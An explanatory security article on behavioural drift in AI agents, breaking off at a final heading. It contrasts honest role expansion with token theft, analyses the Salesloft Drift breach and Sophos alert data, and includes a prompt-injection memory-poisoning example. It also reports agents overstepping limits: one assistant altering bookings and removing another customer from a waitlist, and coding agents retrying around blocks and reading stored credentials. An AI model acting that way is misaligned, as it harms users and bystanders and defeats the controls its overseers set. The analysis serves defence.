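# Behavioural drift in AI agents: telling legitimate growth from an attacker gaining privileges

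## Why honest growth and an attack can look the same

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in what an AI agent does, whatever the cause. An agent that makes more calls, reaches more systems and holds more permissions each month has drifted. Its owners may have given it more work, or an intruder may be using its credentials, and the record of the agent's activity often fits both explanations equally well.

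An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as mail, databases or a command line. There is no agreed definition, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes, but most come close to this one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, describe a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about them, acts, and repeats until it reaches its goal. Because the model chooses each call as it goes, an agent may do the same job with different calls on different days, so a new call stands out less than it would in a conventional script that makes the same calls every night. Zhang and colleagues argue that faults in ordinary software tend to have explicit symptoms, while attacks on LLM-enabled applications cause failures that depend on context and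 are hard to diagnose from the usual signatures.

An agent has to sign in to any system it calls. It does so under an agent identity, which is the account, token or key to which other systems log its actions. A token is a string of characters that a server accepts as proof of authorisation, and anyone who holds a copy can usually act as the agent. Many tokens come from OAuth, an authorisation standard. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes OAuth as the primary method of authorising agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Each identity has permissions, each of which is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading invoices or sending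 mail from a particular mailbox.

An agent's permissions can grow through role expansion or privilege escalation. Role expansion is a deliberate widening of the agent's work by the people responsible for it. Privilege escalation means gaining the use of permissions beyond those the owner meant the agent to have. MITRE D3FEND's *Privilege Escalation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, associates the term with an adversary seeking higher-level permissions. Under either definition, escalation differs from role expansion in what somebody intended, which an activity log does not record.

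Often the owner has not written them down either. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish "least privilege" (only the access a task needs) for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment, and whether policies can change when the agent gets new tools. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on these questions.

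### One curve, two stories

A hypothetical invoicing agent starts out making 200 calls a day in one system, with three permissions. By the eighth week, it makes 1,600 calls a day in four systems and has nine permissions.

| Week | Calls a day | Systems | Permissions | Access added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 3 | Invoice ledger: read, draft, mark as paid |
| 3 | 400 | 2 | 5 | Mailbox: read, send |
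| 5 | 800 | 3 | 7 | Supplier register: read, edit |
| 8 | 1,600 | 4 | 9 | Payment platform: read, prepare a payment |

In the first version, the finance team likes the agent and keeps giving it more duties. In week three, the team has it chase late payers, which requires a mailbox. In week five, a clerk leaves and the agent takes over the supplier register. In week eight, the quarter closes and the team has the agent prepare payments. Each time, somebody requests two more permissions through the company's access portal under the agent's identity, and the portal grants them automatically because the account belongs to the finance group.

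In the second version, the finance team adds nothing. In week two, somebody steals the agent's token from a scheduling tool that kept a copy. The thief reads the mailbox to learn which suppliers the company pays and when, then moves on to the register that holds their bank details and finally to the payment platform. The requests go through the same portal under the same identity, and the portal grants them for the same reason.

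The numbers of calls, systems and permissions follow the same curve over time in both versions. The full trace, meaning the recorded sequence of tool calls with their arguments and results, may well differ, since a changed bank account number would appear as an argument to a call.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. Because all of this happens under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. This scenario combines the two stories,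 since the owner supplies the excess access and the attacker only has to use it. If the thief in the invoicing example had waited until week nine, the theft could have happened without any change in the permission count. MITRE D3FEND's *Valid Accounts* lists the abuse of existing credentials as a way to gain initial access, keep that access and obtain higher privileges, among other things.

The usual defence is a baseline, a statistical description of an agent's ordinary behaviour against which a monitor compares new behaviour. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes two tests that a baseline for a single identity supports. One checks for novelty, such as a destination the identity has never contacted or a dataset it has never read. The other computes a z-score, which is how many standard deviations a count is from its average. If the invoicing agent's early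 traffic averaged 200 calls a day with a standard deviation of 20, then 1,600 calls is a z-score of 70. Each of the three new systems also trips the novelty test. The monitor correctly detects the change, but its alerts are the same whether the finance team or the thief caused it.

Better calibration helps with part of this problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running an agent repeatedly through similar scenarios to find the threshold where normal variation or adaptation becomes "unwarranted drift". Repeated runs can measure how much an agent varies when nobody has changed its job, but whether a larger change is unwarranted depends on whether somebody wanted it. *MCPShield* (2026), a monitor for the servers that supply agents with tools, uses a language model to score drift from 1 to 5. The prompt includes a warning that new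 domains and changed tool counts can be benign.

Researchers have not solved this problem. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points to "goal-conditioned" drift detection as a way to separate legitimate adaptation from suspicious shifts. For the invoicing agent, that would mean checking the new calls against its current duties, which is reliable only if the list of duties comes from a trustworthy source. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* and listed as an open question how a monitor can tell legitimate goal adaptation from adversarial drift without substantially restricting useful autonomy.

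### Honest use climbs too

The best public figures suggest that honest owners routinely expand what their agents do, so the two-story example is relevant in practice. These figures come from Anthropic, the maker of the coding agent Claude Code.

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and a session can contain many turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the user base doubled. The median stayed around 45 seconds. The growth was therefore concentrated in the longest turns, which are also the ones a monitor for unusual behaviour would examine. The rise was smooth across model releases. Better models alone should have produced a jump at each release,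 so Anthropic suggests that growing trust among heavy users and more ambitious tasks also contributed.

Users also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%, so experienced users were still watching, but had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong.

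Standing permissions also grow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules are broad. Some allow any shell command, and many more allow a whole interpreter such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same access. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

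All of this evidence comes from one vendor and mostly from programmers, and the August figures appeared in a post arguing for a new default setting. None of it measures how many calls an office agent makes each day. It does show that large numbers of ordinary users let agents run longer, supervise them less and give them broader permissions, with no attacker involved. A rule that treated any of these changes as a sign of compromise would flag a large share of customers.

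### What the curve is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a piece of evidence should move an analyst between two explanations. Write $A$ for attack, $G$ for honest growth and $E$ for the evidence. In odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(G \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid G)}$$

The left side is the odds of attack against growth after seeing the evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds before seeing it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if there is an attack divided by its probability if the growth is honest.

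Suppose the invoicing agent's curve is equally likely whether a thief or the finance team is behind it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the curve doesn't change the odds between the two explanations, however steep it is. The z-score of 70 all but rules out the hypothesis that nothing about the agent's work has changed, but it doesn't help distinguish the thief from the finance team.

To update the odds, an analyst needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. One candidate is a change record, such as a ticket, approval or code change showing who widened an agent's role, when and why. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 999, and that the record is missing in 95% of attacks and in 20% of honest expansions, where busy teams forget to file it. A missing record then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75, which raises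 the odds of an attack to 4.75 to 999, a probability of about 0.5%.

That is nearly five times the starting probability but still very low, in large part because 20% of honest expansions also lack a ticket. If the company kept better records and only 2% lacked one, a missing ticket would be ten times as informative. The ratio would rise to 47.5 and the probability to about 4.5%.

Suppose a second signal, independent of the first, is that the calls come from a network address the company's servers have not used before. If this happens in 80% of attacks and 4% of honest expansions, its likelihood ratio is 20. Multiplying the earlier odds of 4.75 to 999 by 20 gives 95 to 999, or about a 9% probability of an attack. Honest growth is still about ten times as likely, even though both signals point clearly towards an attack.

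The probability of an attack is only 9% because the prior is low. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the same evidence would give 49%. The prior usually comes from the base rate, the share of monitored agents that are really under attack. Where attacks are rare, the same arithmetic lowers a detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are real. A 9% probability may still justify a five-minute phone call to the finance team, but it is a poor basis for cutting off the agent at the close of a quarter.

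### When two signals are really one

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent both among honest expansions and among attacks, a condition that real organisations easily break. In either group, a missing record must not make a new address any more likely.

Haste can cause a new address and a missing record to occur together in honest expansions, because a team that rushes its agent to a new cloud host may also skip the ticket. Suppose the new address still occurs in 4% of honest expansions overall, but in 16% of the undocumented ones and 1% of the rest. Once the analyst knows that the record is missing, the new address multiplies the odds of an attack by only 0.8 / 0.16 = 5. The probability of attack is then about 2.3%, and an analyst who multiplied by 20 has overstated it nearly fourfold.

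An attacker who can write change records does more harm, because the analyst will then underestimate the chance of an attack. Suppose the ticketing system holds both the change records and the list of approved addresses. On the figures above, an analyst who treats the two checks as independent will calculate that both come out clean in 1% of attacks (0.05 × 0.2) and about 77% of honest expansions (0.8 × 0.96). On finding a proper ticket and an approved address, the analyst will therefore divide the odds of attack by 77. But the checks are not independent, because an intruder with one stolen login that has write access to the system can forge both entries. If the intruder does this, both checks come out clean in practically every attack, and the analyst should instead multiply the odds of attack by about 1.3.

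A change record is therefore most useful when the agent's identity cannot create or edit it and the person named in it remembers requesting the change.

### Permitted steps that add up to something nobody authorised

An attacker, or a confused agent, can also do damage without exceeding any of the agent's permissions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls this semantic privilege escalation and defines it as a sequence of tool calls in which the system has authorised the effect of each call, but the effect of the whole sequence exceeds the scope that anyone intended to authorise.

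The invoicing agent in week eight can do this in three steps. It edits a supplier's bank details, which it is allowed to do because suppliers change banks. It marks an old invoice as unpaid, assuming that the right to mark invoices as paid also allows corrections. It prepares a payment to that supplier. An access check that looks at one call at a time passes all three, and the company now has a payment to a stranger's account ready to send. Accountants have long given the first and third jobs to different people to prevent this. Between weeks five and eight, the finance team gave both to the agent without anyone deciding to combine them.

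Nobody noticed because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. Three permissions form three pairs, while nine form 36. Whoever approved the ninth permission reviewed one operation but, in effect, also approved eight new pairings with the existing permissions. Privilege creep, the build-up of permissions that were once needed but never revoked, keeps such combinations available long after the work that justified them has ended.

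The steps of an attack can also be weeks apart. Chu describes a hypothetical customer-support agent with long-term memory. A user attaches a PDF to a ticket, and the PDF contains, in microscopic type, an instruction to remember that certain refunds need no verification. In this technique, called prompt injection, an attacker redirects an agent toward the attacker's own goal by planting instructions in content the agent reads. The agent saves the instruction to its memory. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Both session logs look routine, since the first shows an ordinary ticket and the second an ordinary refund.

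To catch either case, a monitor has to follow data from one call to the next, and sometimes from one session to another. Not everyone can do this. Anthropic has no reliable way to link requests to its public API into sessions, so it analyses that traffic one call at a time. The company running the agent can usually see more, but even then, Baek and colleagues consider it an open question whether rules over whole sequences can catch the harm before an irreversible step when each action looks benign on its own.

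### The agent that exceeds its task unprompted

Some drift is neither honest growth nor an attack, because an agent can exceed its permissions on its own while pursuing a user's task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that agents escalate their privileges only when adversarial input from outside prompts them to. That assumption makes a defence easier to design, but a reported case contradicts it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a press report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted time frame. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The agency classed this as specification gaming, which means reaching the stated objective by a route that conflicts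 with what the user wanted.

In the invoicing example, the third explanation is that the agent was told to get overdue invoices settled, found that it needed the mailbox and the supplier register, and asked the portal for access to both. Nobody stole the token or extended the agent's duties. The curve is again the same. The change record is also missing, as it would be in an attack, so its absence can't be used to distinguish this case from an attack.

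A new network address can distinguish an attack from an agent overreaching by itself. Suppose that in every thousand cases, one is an attack, nine are overreach and 990 are honest growth, and that the record is missing in 95% of both the attacks and the overreach cases. When the record is missing, the probability of overreach is about 4% and that of attack about 0.5%. Suppose also that a new address appears in 4% of overreach cases, the same rate as for honest growth, because an overreaching agent runs on its usual server. If the analyst also finds a new address, and the two signals are independent, the probability of attack rises to about 8% and that of overreach falls to just below 4%. Without a new address, any fault is far more likely to be in the agent's instructions, and replacing the token would not fix it.

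## The Salesloft Drift break-in of 2025: a stolen chat agent's access

In August 2025, attackers used the access of an AI chat agent called Drift to copy customer records from companies around the world. Drift, made by the sales-software company Salesloft, answers visitors on a company's website and passes their details to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support tickets. Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentions only a small number of customers, which may be true as a share of all its customers.

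### What the attackers stole

The attackers stole OAuth tokens, which let Drift use Salesforce without a user's password. To connect the two products, an administrator at the customer logs in to Salesforce, often with a second factor such as a code on a phone, and approves the permissions Drift requests. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token and a refresh token. Drift attaches the access token to each request, and Salesforce checks that the token is valid and its permissions cover the request. When the access token expires, Drift uses the refresh token to get a new one, with no human involved.

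The theft bypassed multi-factor authentication, as Konthalapally points out in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue*, because a thief with a copied token never sees a login page. Salesforce logged the thief's requests under the Drift integration's account, and an administrator had approved the permissions. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026), which reviews this break-in and several similar ones, concludes that the malicious activity "often appeared indistinguishable from legitimate Salesforce usage".

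According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code, from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens that customers' integrations relied on. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

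The attackers copied Drift's tokens and used them to send their own requests. The published accounts describe no prompt injection or tampering with Drift's language model. The case therefore provides good evidence about how stolen access looks to the system that receives the calls, but little about an agent whose reasoning an attacker has redirected. A redirected agent would normally make its calls from its usual servers with its usual software, so two of the most useful signals in this case would be missing.

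### Cloudflare's log, step by step

The internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the attack on its Salesforce account, with times in UTC. Visitors to Cloudflare's website could contact the company through Drift, and Cloudflare used Salesforce for support tickets, which Salesforce calls cases.

The attacker left the first trace at 11:51 on 9 August by testing whether an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer still worked. The check failed, and it did not involve Drift's account. The request carried the name of TruffleHog, an open-source program that searches text for passwords and keys. A team expanding the Drift integration would have no reason to test such a token, but a customer's security team might well do so after finding an old key in its code. TruffleHog is also a popular tool, which Larsen and colleagues recommend to victims for finding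 exposed secrets, so one failed check with it would hardly stand out.

At 22:14:08 on 12 August, the attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential. One second later, the attacker requested a list of every type of record in the account. A developer about to extend an integration may well start with the same request. If Drift's account had never made it before, a novelty test would flag both the developer and the attacker. However, the attacker connected from an AWS address that Drift did not use.

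The attacker came back at 19:33 the next evening and, in nine seconds, listed the record types again, asked for the structure of a case and ran a broad query over cases. Cloudflare counts this as the start of the data theft. A team that wanted Drift to look up a visitor's open tickets would take similar steps, since it has to learn the fields and then fetch some records as a test. The kind of data requested helps distinguish the two only if the observer knows what Cloudflare wanted Drift to do. A chatbot that collects sales leads doesn't need old support tickets, but one that answers support questions might.

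A change record could supply that knowledge, but it would probably be weaker evidence here than for the invoicing agent. Drift belongs to an outside vendor, which can release a feature that reads new kinds of records without anyone at the customer filing a ticket, so legitimate expansions may often have no change record. A genuine approval can also be worthless as evidence. In a separate campaign that Microsoft describes, callers posing as IT support talked employees into authorising a malicious app in Salesforce. On 13 August, asking Salesloft whether Drift had started reading cases would have been more informative than searching for a ticket.

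The attacker explored further on 14 August, counting the accounts, contacts and users shortly after midnight. At 04:34 the attacker requested up to 5,000 rows of history showing which staff had worked on which cases. At 11:09, within nine seconds, the attacker checked whether this was a live system or a test copy, fetched details of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, and looked up the limits on API use. Cloudflare believes the attacker looked them up to avoid detection. A developer planning a large synchronisation would also count the records, confirm it was the right system and check the limits, to keep the job from failing halfway.

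The query about recent users is harder to explain as a new chatbot feature, although a chatbot that hands visitors over to staff could need a similar query. Its wording would have been better evidence of an attack than its subject, because Larsen and colleagues print an almost identical query, with the same list of fields and the same limit of 20, among the examples from the wider campaign. Cloudflare could not have noticed the repetition from its own logs. Salesforce was better placed to notice it because it hosts all the victims' accounts.

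Cloudflare reports that it then saw no activity from the attacker for nearly 48 hours. The published entries are 56 hours apart, so the timeline may omit some later queries on the 14th. At 19:28 on 16 August, the attacker counted the cases and did nothing else. Cloudflare calls this a dry run for the theft, but someone preparing an approved export would also count the cases.

The next day, the attacker logged in at 11:11:23 from a new address at DigitalOcean, a hosting company, counted the cases again, and at 11:11:56 started a job through Salesforce's bulk interface, which is designed to move large numbers of records. The job exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. Twenty-four seconds later, the attacker deleted the job.

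An honest team could use the same interface and finish just as quickly, so speed doesn't help distinguish legitimate use from an attack here. The deletion is better evidence. Some programs delete their finished jobs, but a team that has just run its first full export has good reason to keep the job until it has checked the result. Cloudflare still reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues also report that the attacker deleted query jobs in the wider campaign without affecting the logs.

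A monitor that counted calls would have had very little to detect. Cloudflare's timeline lists three logins and 14 requests from the first Salesforce login to the day before the export. Even if some are missing, a busy website chatbot could make more calls than that in an hour. The attacker then stole the data in a single job. Nothing in the timeline suggests that Drift's permissions grew, because the attacker could do everything with the access Drift already had. There was no rising curve like the one in the invoicing example. The volume of data leaving Salesforce did jump, and Cloudflare now advises companies to monitor for large exports and logins from unfamiliar locations.

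### Where the calls came from

The most useful signal, the source IP address, was present from the first login under Drift's name. Salesloft told its partners that all Drift traffic should come from a published set of IP addresses, and that they should investigate any successful connection from elsewhere. Both addresses in Cloudflare's timeline were outside that set.

The identity company Okta, which also used Drift, had already made this a rule by configuring Salesforce to accept connections only from approved addresses. When the attackers tried a stolen Drift token against Okta's account, Salesforce rejected it because the connection came from an unapproved address, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Okta's chief security officer told CyberScoop that the company had found a "short burst of attempts" from outside its approved range.

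In the first section, 4% of the invoicing agent's honest expansions were assumed to come from a new address. The figure should be much lower for a product like Drift. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) explains that software that presents tokens to an API typically connects from a fairly fixed range of addresses, and that Drift's range was available before the attack. Even if a customer gives Drift ten times as much work, the calls will still come from Drift's servers. The main innocent explanation for an unlisted address is that the vendor has moved some servers and not yet updated the list.

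The check has to use the exact list of approved addresses. Drift ran on AWS, and the attacker's first address was also at AWS, so a rule based only on the hosting provider would have missed everything before the day of the export. A list of approved addresses is also safer than a list of known bad ones. Microsoft had to remove two addresses from its published indicators after discovering that they belonged to a researcher, and any company that had blocked or investigated traffic because of them would have been responding to a false alarm.

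Many companies don't restrict addresses in this way, even though the method is simple. CyberScoop reports that setting it up is manual and often laborious, and needs input from every vendor in the chain. Okta says many cloud software providers don't offer the feature. Alternatively, an OAuth extension called DPoP can bind each token cryptographically to the client that requested it. The client then has to prove with each request that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

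Client software is weaker evidence. Programs usually identify themselves with a short label, the user agent, but they set it themselves, so a familiar label proves little. Cloudflare lists five user agents from the attack. Two belong to common Python tools that an honest developer might also use, and a third is TruffleHog's. Larsen and colleagues mark only the other two, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" and "Salesforce-CLI/1.0", as malicious. An unfamiliar label is more informative when an integration has used the same software for months, although a legitimate upgrade can also change the label.

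Microsoft has since added alerts for Salesforce apps that connect from a new address, read a new type of record or call a new part of the API. The last two would also go off when a vendor releases a new feature. If they also required a new address, they would ignore most legitimate changes but would still have caught the first login at Cloudflare.

### Passwords in the support tickets

Larsen and colleagues judge that the attackers mainly wanted to harvest credentials. After copying the data, the attackers searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores large company databases. Such secrets end up in support tickets because customers paste in keys and logs when asking for help. When Cloudflare searched its own stolen tickets, it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity associated with them.

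An attacker can use each stolen credential to reach another system. The attacker had access to GitHub before gaining access to Drift's cloud environment, then used tokens stored there to enter Salesforce, where tickets contained keys to other companies' systems. Each step gives the attacker new permissions, but Salesforce's logs cannot record the last one, because the attacker searches for keys in a copy of the data that the victim cannot monitor. If a key works, another system logs a successful login with a valid key under a different identity.

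The failed token check at Cloudflare on 9 August may have been one of these steps. Cloudflare doesn't know where the attacker got the token, but suggests it could have come from another Drift customer whose data the attacker had already stolen. If so, Cloudflare's log contained evidence of a theft from another company's Salesforce account three days before the attacker entered Cloudflare's own.

Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, may be a more serious example. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) reports that Gainsight confirmed it was a victim of the Drift campaign. That autumn, attackers used Gainsight's own connections to get into its customers' Salesforce accounts. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that a member of the group ShinyHunters said the group had entered Gainsight with secrets stolen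 in the Drift campaign. That is the attackers' own claim, though it fits with what Google found them searching for. According to Okta, more than 200 organisations had tokens exposed at Gainsight.

Drift also connected to systems other than Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the attackers stole tokens for hundreds of services that customers could connect to Salesloft, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Larsen and colleagues confirmed that on 9 August somebody used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A company that checked only its Salesforce logs would have missed this. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce account was untouched but that the email integration had exposed one mailbox.

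### How long it took to notice

Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue that day, 12 days after the first known thefts from Salesforce and two days after the last. Salesforce credits its own security teams with detecting unusual activity. Neither company describes the activity, so the case doesn't show which signal revealed the attackers. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated for Salesloft, traced the intrusion to 22 March, about five months before anyone raised an alarm.

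The targeted companies learned of the attack from others. On 20 August, Salesloft cancelled every connection between Drift and Salesforce, but Cloudflare had no reason to think this concerned its own data. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, 11 days after the first login and six days after the export. Nobody notified Elastic, which began its own check after the news became public. Okta's defences stopped the attempts against it, but it found them only when it reviewed its logs after hearing about the attack.

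A similar break-in at the market-intelligence company Klue in June 2026 was detected faster. According to *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026), Microsoft lists an address that the attackers used to query Salesforce through Klue's integration on 11 June, and Klue identified unauthorised activity the next day. An export like Cloudflare's takes under four minutes, so even next-day detection may be too late to prevent the theft, but it still leaves time to replace the credentials in the stolen data before somebody uses them.

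### What cutting the connection cost

The first response caused customers fairly little disruption. On 20 August, Salesloft cancelled the tokens and asked administrators to log in again to reconnect Drift. Salesforce went further on 28 August, disabling Drift's connection at 04:09 UTC and every other Salesloft integration later that day.

Users of Salesloft's main product, which helps sales teams manage their calls and emails, lost their link to Salesforce, although the investigation had found no evidence of malicious activity in the product's integrations. New activity no longer reached Salesforce, changes to customer records didn't synchronise in either direction, and automation that depended on those changes stopped. The forecasting tools became inaccessible or showed old data. Staff could still make calls and send emails, and Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) advised them to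 import contacts from spreadsheet files in the meantime.

Salesforce allowed Salesloft's main product to reconnect on 7 September, after ten days. Before synchronisation could resume, each customer had to reconcile the records that had diverged, and Salesloft didn't close the incident until 29 October. Drift users fared worse. Salesloft took the whole chatbot offline on 5 September, which removed it from customers' websites. When Salesloft brought it back on 16 September, some integrations were still missing and Salesforce continued to block it.

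The known thefts from Salesforce had ended ten days before the broad shutdown, so it came too late to protect that data. It was still a defensible precaution, because Google confirmed the same day that the attackers had also stolen Drift's email tokens, and Mandiant had not yet verified that Drift's systems were separate from the rest of Salesloft's. Mandiant completed that check in early September, and Salesforce restored Salesloft's main product soon afterwards. The shutdown affected that product's users for ten days, despite no sign that the product was compromised, because it was unclear how far the attackers had reached.

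## The Sophos data of June 2026: harmless coding agents that set off attack alarms

Coding agents doing legitimate work can look much more suspicious than the thieves in the Drift break-in, who did little that looked unusual until the day of the export. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026, when agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex set off rules that the security company had written to stop intruders on its customers' Windows machines. The source address, the most useful signal in the Drift case, is little help here because these agents run on the developer's own computer and under the developer's account.

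### What a behavioural rule matches

A behavioural rule checks what a program does rather than its identity, so it can catch malware nobody has seen before. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, give the example of a document editor that starts a shell, a program for running typed commands. Such a rule applies the same test on every machine, unlike a baseline. Sophos counted a hit as "downstream" of an AI agent when the agent, or a program it had started, set off the rule.

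A blocking rule stops the action, while a silent rule records it and lets it go ahead. Silent rules cover activity that is worth tracking but too common to forbid. They can also serve as a trial. In an older post, Sophos describes running an updated set of rules silently before allowing a few of them to block. The vendor therefore normally trusts a blocking rule not to interrupt legitimate work before turning it on.

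Sophos sorts the hits by the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. A tactic is the attacker's goal. MITRE defines credential access as trying to steal account names and passwords, execution as trying to run malicious code, and command and control as communicating with compromised systems to control them. Every definition describes what "the adversary" is trying to do, so the label on a hit gives the purpose an attacker would have had, even when a harmless agent took the action.

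Sophos also uses an "Evade" category, which no longer matches a single tactic in MITRE's catalogue. According to *Updates* (2026), MITRE split defence evasion in April into stealth (hiding one's actions) and defence impairment (breaking security tools). The Sophos figures don't separate the two.

### What the percentages count

Credential access made up 56.2% of the blocking hits downstream of agents, and execution made up 28.8%. Among the silent hits, evasion made up 38.5%, command and control 34.0% and execution 11.1%. Sophos attributes the silent pattern to agents making network calls, starting other programs and writing command lines that resemble an attacker's.

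These are shares of hits, counted by machine, so an agent that triggers one rule 50 times on the same laptop adds only one to the count. They can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate without the number of machines where agents worked without triggering anything. Suppose 100 machines triggered a credential rule and all were harmless. The rule would have flagged half the machines running agents if there were 200 of them and one in 2,000 if there were 200,000, but the 56.2% could be the same in both cases.

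Sophos doesn't publish the number of machines, but the rounded percentages suggest that it is small. Four rules account for 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5% of the credential hits. The smallest total that produces all four figures is 47, split into 20, 17, 6 and 4. Among blocking hits, the shares for credential access, execution and a third category (4.1%) match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73. Larger totals could give the same percentages, but both sets would be unlikely to fit such small totals so well if Sophos had counted thousands of machines. The blocking data probably comes from fewer than a hundred machines, all belonging to one vendor's customers. That is enough to show that harmless agents trigger these rules, but the exact shares could easily differ in another week.

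### A browser skill that decrypts stored logins

The most common credential rule fires when a process uses the Windows Data Protection API to decrypt credentials that a browser has stored. Windows ties the encryption to the user's login, so any program running as that user, including malware, can generally decrypt them.

In one of Sophos's examples, the request came from a program in GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills for coding agents. Claude Code called GStack's browsing skill, which started a helper program. The helper started PowerShell, a Windows command shell, which decrypted the browser data and passed it back. The agent was probably automating a browser session for its user. Sophos calls the activity "almost certainly benign" but concludes that the rule should have fired.

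Both judgements are reasonable. A thief would begin with the same step, and the difference would show only in where the decrypted data went afterwards, when it would be too late to block the decryption. Even harmless use is risky, because an agent that holds its user's logins while reading web pages is an attractive target for prompt injection.

Other cases are less clear. On one machine, Claude Code, running with its permission prompts switched off, shut down the browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's credential stores, and listed the entries in Windows' own credential manager. Sophos writes that listing those entries would alone be enough to get one of its analysts on a call. On another machine, Cursor tried to add a script to the folder of programs that Windows starts at login, and a rule blocked it. Sophos judged the agents harmless from context such as file names and the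 chain of processes, but it couldn't see what this script contained and didn't have enough context to confirm its purpose.

### Retrying after a block

The most important example for telling agents from intruders came from Codex. It tried to download a Python installer from python.org, the language's official site, using a Windows tool meant for managing certificates. Attackers often use that tool to fetch malware because it is already on the machine, so a rule blocked the attempt. One second later, Codex tried again with a different destination for the file. Ten minutes later, it tried several more variations and then, within three seconds, switched to another built-in Windows tool for transferring files, which a different rule blocked.

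A switch to another tool after a block used to suggest a person at the keyboard. A conventional script runs the steps its author wrote, so it fails or repeats a step that is blocked, while a human intruder reads the error and tries another way. Sophos calls this pivot "exactly what separates an active adversary from a dumb script". Coding agents also read the error and try something else, which is much of what makes them useful.

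We can express the loss as a drop in the likelihood ratio, using invented numbers. Suppose 60% of human intruders switch tools after a block, while only 1% of harmless programs do, because nearly all of them are fixed scripts. A switch then multiplies the odds of an attack by 60. Now suppose half of the harmless programs that run into a block are agents, and 40% of those agents switch. The share of blocked harmless programs that switch rises to 20.5%, and a switch multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 3.

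Retry speed doesn't distinguish a harmless agent from an attacker. A retry after one second points to a machine rather than a person, but the attacker may also be using an agent, and Sophos (2026) notes in its AI security report that AI assistance doesn't show up in the telemetry of many incidents. What a program requests is better evidence, and Codex kept requesting the same installer from the same legitimate site.

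Misreading a retry can also affect more than one command. Sophos's Adaptive Attack Protection puts a device into a stricter mode when the software detects a "hands-on-keyboard" attack, and then blocks actions that are usually harmless but that attackers often abuse. This feature accounts for 4.1% of the blocking hits. In every case Sophos examined, it had stopped an agent from running a little-known program that did not appear malicious.

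### How often such alarms are real

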